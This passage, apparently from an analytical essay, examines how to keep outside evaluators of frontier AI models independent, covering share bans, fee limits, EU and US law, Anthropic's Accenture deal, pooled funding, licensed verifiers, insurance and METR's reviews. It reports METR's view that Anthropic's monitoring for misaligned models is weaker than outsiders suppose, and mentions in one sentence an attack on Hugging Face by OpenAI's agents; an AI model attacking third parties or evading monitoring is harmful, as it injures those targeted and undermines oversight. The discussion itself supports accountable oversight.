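The proposed share ban is much narrower than the auditors' rule because Brundage and colleagues fear that a strict ban would leave too few qualified people. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full time at specialist organisations evaluating the most capable models, and many experts own shares in the companies that build them. Former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also had trouble selling their shares when the paper appeared in January 2026, because both companies were private.

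The shortage is real, but the exemption for junior auditors is risky because someone who decides which of a model's answers are dangerous can bias the findings before the lead auditor sees them. Disclosing that person's shares would not correct biased grades. As with safety staff, a safer exception would let shareholders give technical advice but not grade the results.

The case for exempting Anthropic's shareholders has also weakened since the listing, because an evaluator who used to work there can sell their shares once the lock-up ends. OpenAI's former staff may still be unable to sell theirs, so an exemption might make sense for them for longer.

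Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for former employees generally. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, someone who recently left a developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task, but could not lead the audit. They recognise that a lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who does the real work, and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings.

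The revenue limit is also hard to apply when there are few clients. In other industries, the usual benchmark for fees from one client is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total. An evaluator with equal fees from every client would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of work. The second option helps only if that work comes from other clients, because selling consulting to the same developer would make the evaluator more dependent on it.

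Their oversight body would set standards, accredit auditors, fine them and withdraw accreditation. A government would approve its standards, and much of its board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They also want several governments to be able to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could capture the body. The body could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and asking it to repeat the work. This resembles the rechecks in Gujarat and would be a stronger test than reading the first auditor's files.

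### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues listed Meta and the Chinese developers as notable companies that had not signed as of January 2026.

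Under the Code, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. The Code sets no numerical limit on evaluators' shareholdings or on how much of their income can come from one developer. A strict independence rule could lead to fewer outside evaluations, since a developer that found no eligible evaluator could skip the evaluation.

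California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A company can comply by reporting that it used none. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. Neither law regulates evaluators' shareholdings, fees or future jobs. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill requiring annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it.

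Companies have promised more than these laws require. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own equity in the developer they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also says that Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

American government testers face stricter rules than private ones. Staff of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models before release, must follow a federal criminal law on conflicts of interest. It bars government employees from working on a matter that would affect their own finances, those of a spouse or minor child, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job.

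An exemption allows employees to work on a matter involving specific companies if they own no more than $15,000 of publicly traded shares in those affected, whereas an auditor could not own any shares in a company being audited. The exemption does not cover private companies, so in October, before Anthropic was listed, a tester with $14,000 of its shares would have needed special permission to evaluate its models. Now that Anthropic is listed, the tester can evaluate them without that permission unless the agency has a stricter rule.

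### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit, but there has been little progress. In September, Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged, when it announced the deal, that pooled or government funding would be better.

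Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, far below a 10% limit on revenue from one client. But Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and the contract could matter far more to Faculty's managers than to Accenture as a whole. Similarly, a large audit client matters more to the office that serves it than to the whole firm.

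Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and it has a separate partnership with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude. A damaging evaluation could make those services harder to sell. The SEC bars accounting firms from this kind of direct business partnership with audit clients. A rule that applied only to evaluation fees would not cover the partnership, which may be the more serious conflict.

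### Pooled funding and assigned evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would have to switch developers after a set period. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million.

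An evaluator paid this way could criticise one developer without losing its fee. Evaluators as a group would still benefit from the industry's growth, since the fund would rise with AI spending, but a single report would have little effect on that spending.

The fund's weakness is that developers would contribute voluntarily, so they could pay less after a run of harsh reports. American companies cannot refuse to pay the levy that funds PCAOB inspections. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, could get the fund started. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) treats outside assessment as something its members can use "where appropriate" to supplement their own. A fund would need to be more independent of developers than that, and the law would probably have to require them to contribute.

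The fund also has to stop developers from choosing their evaluator. Random assignment did this for pollution auditors in Gujarat, but they are easier to swap than AI evaluators. If only two organisations can properly test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, the developer can try to please both. Learning how a developer's systems work also takes time, so assignments would probably have to last two or three years. Developers may object to an evaluator that has just seen a competitor's secrets. The fund could accept such objections on security grounds, but it should publish how often each developer makes them, because developers could otherwise use them to avoid strict evaluators.

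### State-licensed verifiers

Other proposals let developers choose their evaluator, but only from organisations licensed by the state. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this "regulatory markets". Governments would set safety outcomes, and private verifiers would compete to certify that developers achieve them. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. They say verifiers are closer to the technology and that competition should push them to improve their methods.

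AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, describes federal and state efforts on outside verification of AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut passed a law this spring that sets up a pilot with up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A California bill that would have protected developers from some lawsuits failed this session, and Virginia is studying the idea of outside verification.

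The essay objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers, which would give verifiers a financial reason to lower their standards. Competition could make this worse, because developers may prefer whichever licensed verifier is easiest to satisfy.

Supporters can reply that a verifier that certifies an unsafe company risks losing its licence, and with it every client. As in DeAngelo's model, this threat is weaker for a verifier with few clients. Suppose a verifier has five clients, each paying the same fee. It loses one client if it refuses a certificate but risks losing all five if it grants one dishonestly, so refusing is more profitable only if the chance of losing the licence is above 20%. With 50 clients, the threshold would be 2%. The state would therefore have to inspect AI verifiers' work very closely.

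The threat of losing a licence, like other penalties, would deter corruption more than unconscious bias, but a state that repeated some of the tests could detect both.

### Liability insurance

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses money when something goes wrong, so it has a reason to want accurate evaluations. Developers could still shop for a lenient insurer, but leniency would be expensive for the insurer. Brundage and colleagues agree that insurers would make good customers for auditors, though they don't recommend any payment model yet because there is little evidence about the alternatives.

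Insurance works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion, and there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. The insurer expects to lose $10 million a year, while the total expected damage is $1 billion a year. The insurer has no financial reason to spend more than $10 million a year on preventing the disaster, even if spending $100 million would be well worth it for society. A higher limit would help, but only up to the point where a payout would bankrupt the insurer, because it can't lose more than it has.

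Koivula and Tlaie also doubt that insurers can handle risks that might strike everywhere at once. Car insurers can learn from thousands of separate accidents every year and spread the losses across customers, but there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from, and one could affect many policies at the same time. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly.

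Insurance could still pay for evaluations of more ordinary harms, such as fraud or data theft. For the worst risks, a compulsory pool with assigned evaluators looks better, because nobody has to put a price on a catastrophe.

### What an unpaid reviewer told Anthropic

None of these payment arrangements guarantees an evaluator access to unreleased models. METR shows how independent an evaluator can be when it takes no fee but still needs a developer's cooperation.

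In October, three METR employees assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of the company's safeguards and training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misaligned models with confidence, and they were not sure that the company's methods would detect a rise in risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

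Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR made small changes to the wording and method after hearing from the company, but changed none of its conclusions. That is encouraging, but METR had agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, and blocking the review would have been embarrassing because Anthropic had recently promised more outside scrutiny.

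METR has disagreed with Anthropic more directly at other times. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of models automating AI research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

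These cases show that an unpaid reviewer can criticise a developer, but a paid evaluator might have reached the same conclusions. There is no comparable set of reviews by evaluators who charged Anthropic, so it is unclear whether refusing fees affected the findings.

### Dependence on access

METR has been open about how its need for access affects its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and see a wide range of private information. METR let each company withdraw without public disclosure before the company approved the release of any of that information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew because it disliked what METR found.

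METR said its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced this offer and some smaller decisions. It objected only to fairly serious redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided drawing attention to comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions. Each of these choices was defensible, but together they resemble the marginal judgements that Bazerman and his co-authors expected auditors to make in the client's favour.

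The companies' rights have varied from one publication to the next.

| METR's publication | What developers could do | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk report, early 2026 | Leave silently, or redact their own private information | Some supporting details removed |
| Misalignment review, October | Veto the review or redact any of it | No redactions |
| Assessment of AI-assisted research, November | Redact private information | Most of the best evidence removed |

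METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers move faster, but let METR publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's word for the conclusions, so METR's own independence matters more. Under the terms of the assessment, METR could at least reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected important findings.

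Anthropic had begun giving METR more access in mid-October, three weeks before that assessment appeared. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. This makes it much harder for the company to hide a problem from the evaluators.

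In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that the outside evaluator METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the standards for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw.

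Gyges may overstate what the accounting rules prohibit. The SEC's specific bans cover money, jobs and close family, but not friends or shared offices. Its general test is broader, though, and a reasonable outsider might well doubt an evaluator whose friends worked on the model. Evaluators could treat friendships as they treat share ownership, and keep people with close friends on a project from judging it. Because the field is small, they would need to recruit from outside its usual social circle.

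The access problem needs a different remedy. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have a legal right to be there. A developer could give evaluators some of the same security by signing a multi-year contract that it could end only if an independent arbitrator found a serious breach, such as a leak. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would discourage refusals, though a company could still decline to hire an auditor unless the law required one.

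### Donors who own AI shares

Evaluators that refuse developers' money often rely on donors who made theirs from AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic. Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Only Anthropic has listed so far.

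Other organisations that study AI depend on the same funding source. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October alone. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees doesn't cover investors. It may also not cover money that employees give to a pooled fund whose managers then decide to fund METR.

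Suppose an evaluator spends $40 million a year and gets half of it from people whose wealth is mostly in AI shares. If those shares fell by 20% and the donors cut their giving by the same percentage, the evaluator would lose $4 million, or a tenth of its budget. This is a weaker conflict than owning the shares, because the evaluator's staff would not lose their own savings and donors can keep giving the same amount after a fall. One evaluator's report is also unlikely to lower share prices across the whole industry.

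Donors' opinions could affect an evaluator's independence more than their shareholdings do. Many donors fund evaluators because they fear AI, so an evaluator that kept finding models safe might struggle to raise money. This would pressure evaluators to judge models harshly, and the auditor rules don't cover that pressure because auditors don't depend on donations.

Evaluators could reduce both pressures by raising money from governments and from donors without large AI holdings. METR already receives some money from Britain's AI Security Institute and from a contract with the European AI Office. Evaluators could also publish which major donors own shares in the companies they test. Asking for several years' funding in cash at the start would prevent donors from cutting a grant because of a disappointing report or a fall in the share price.
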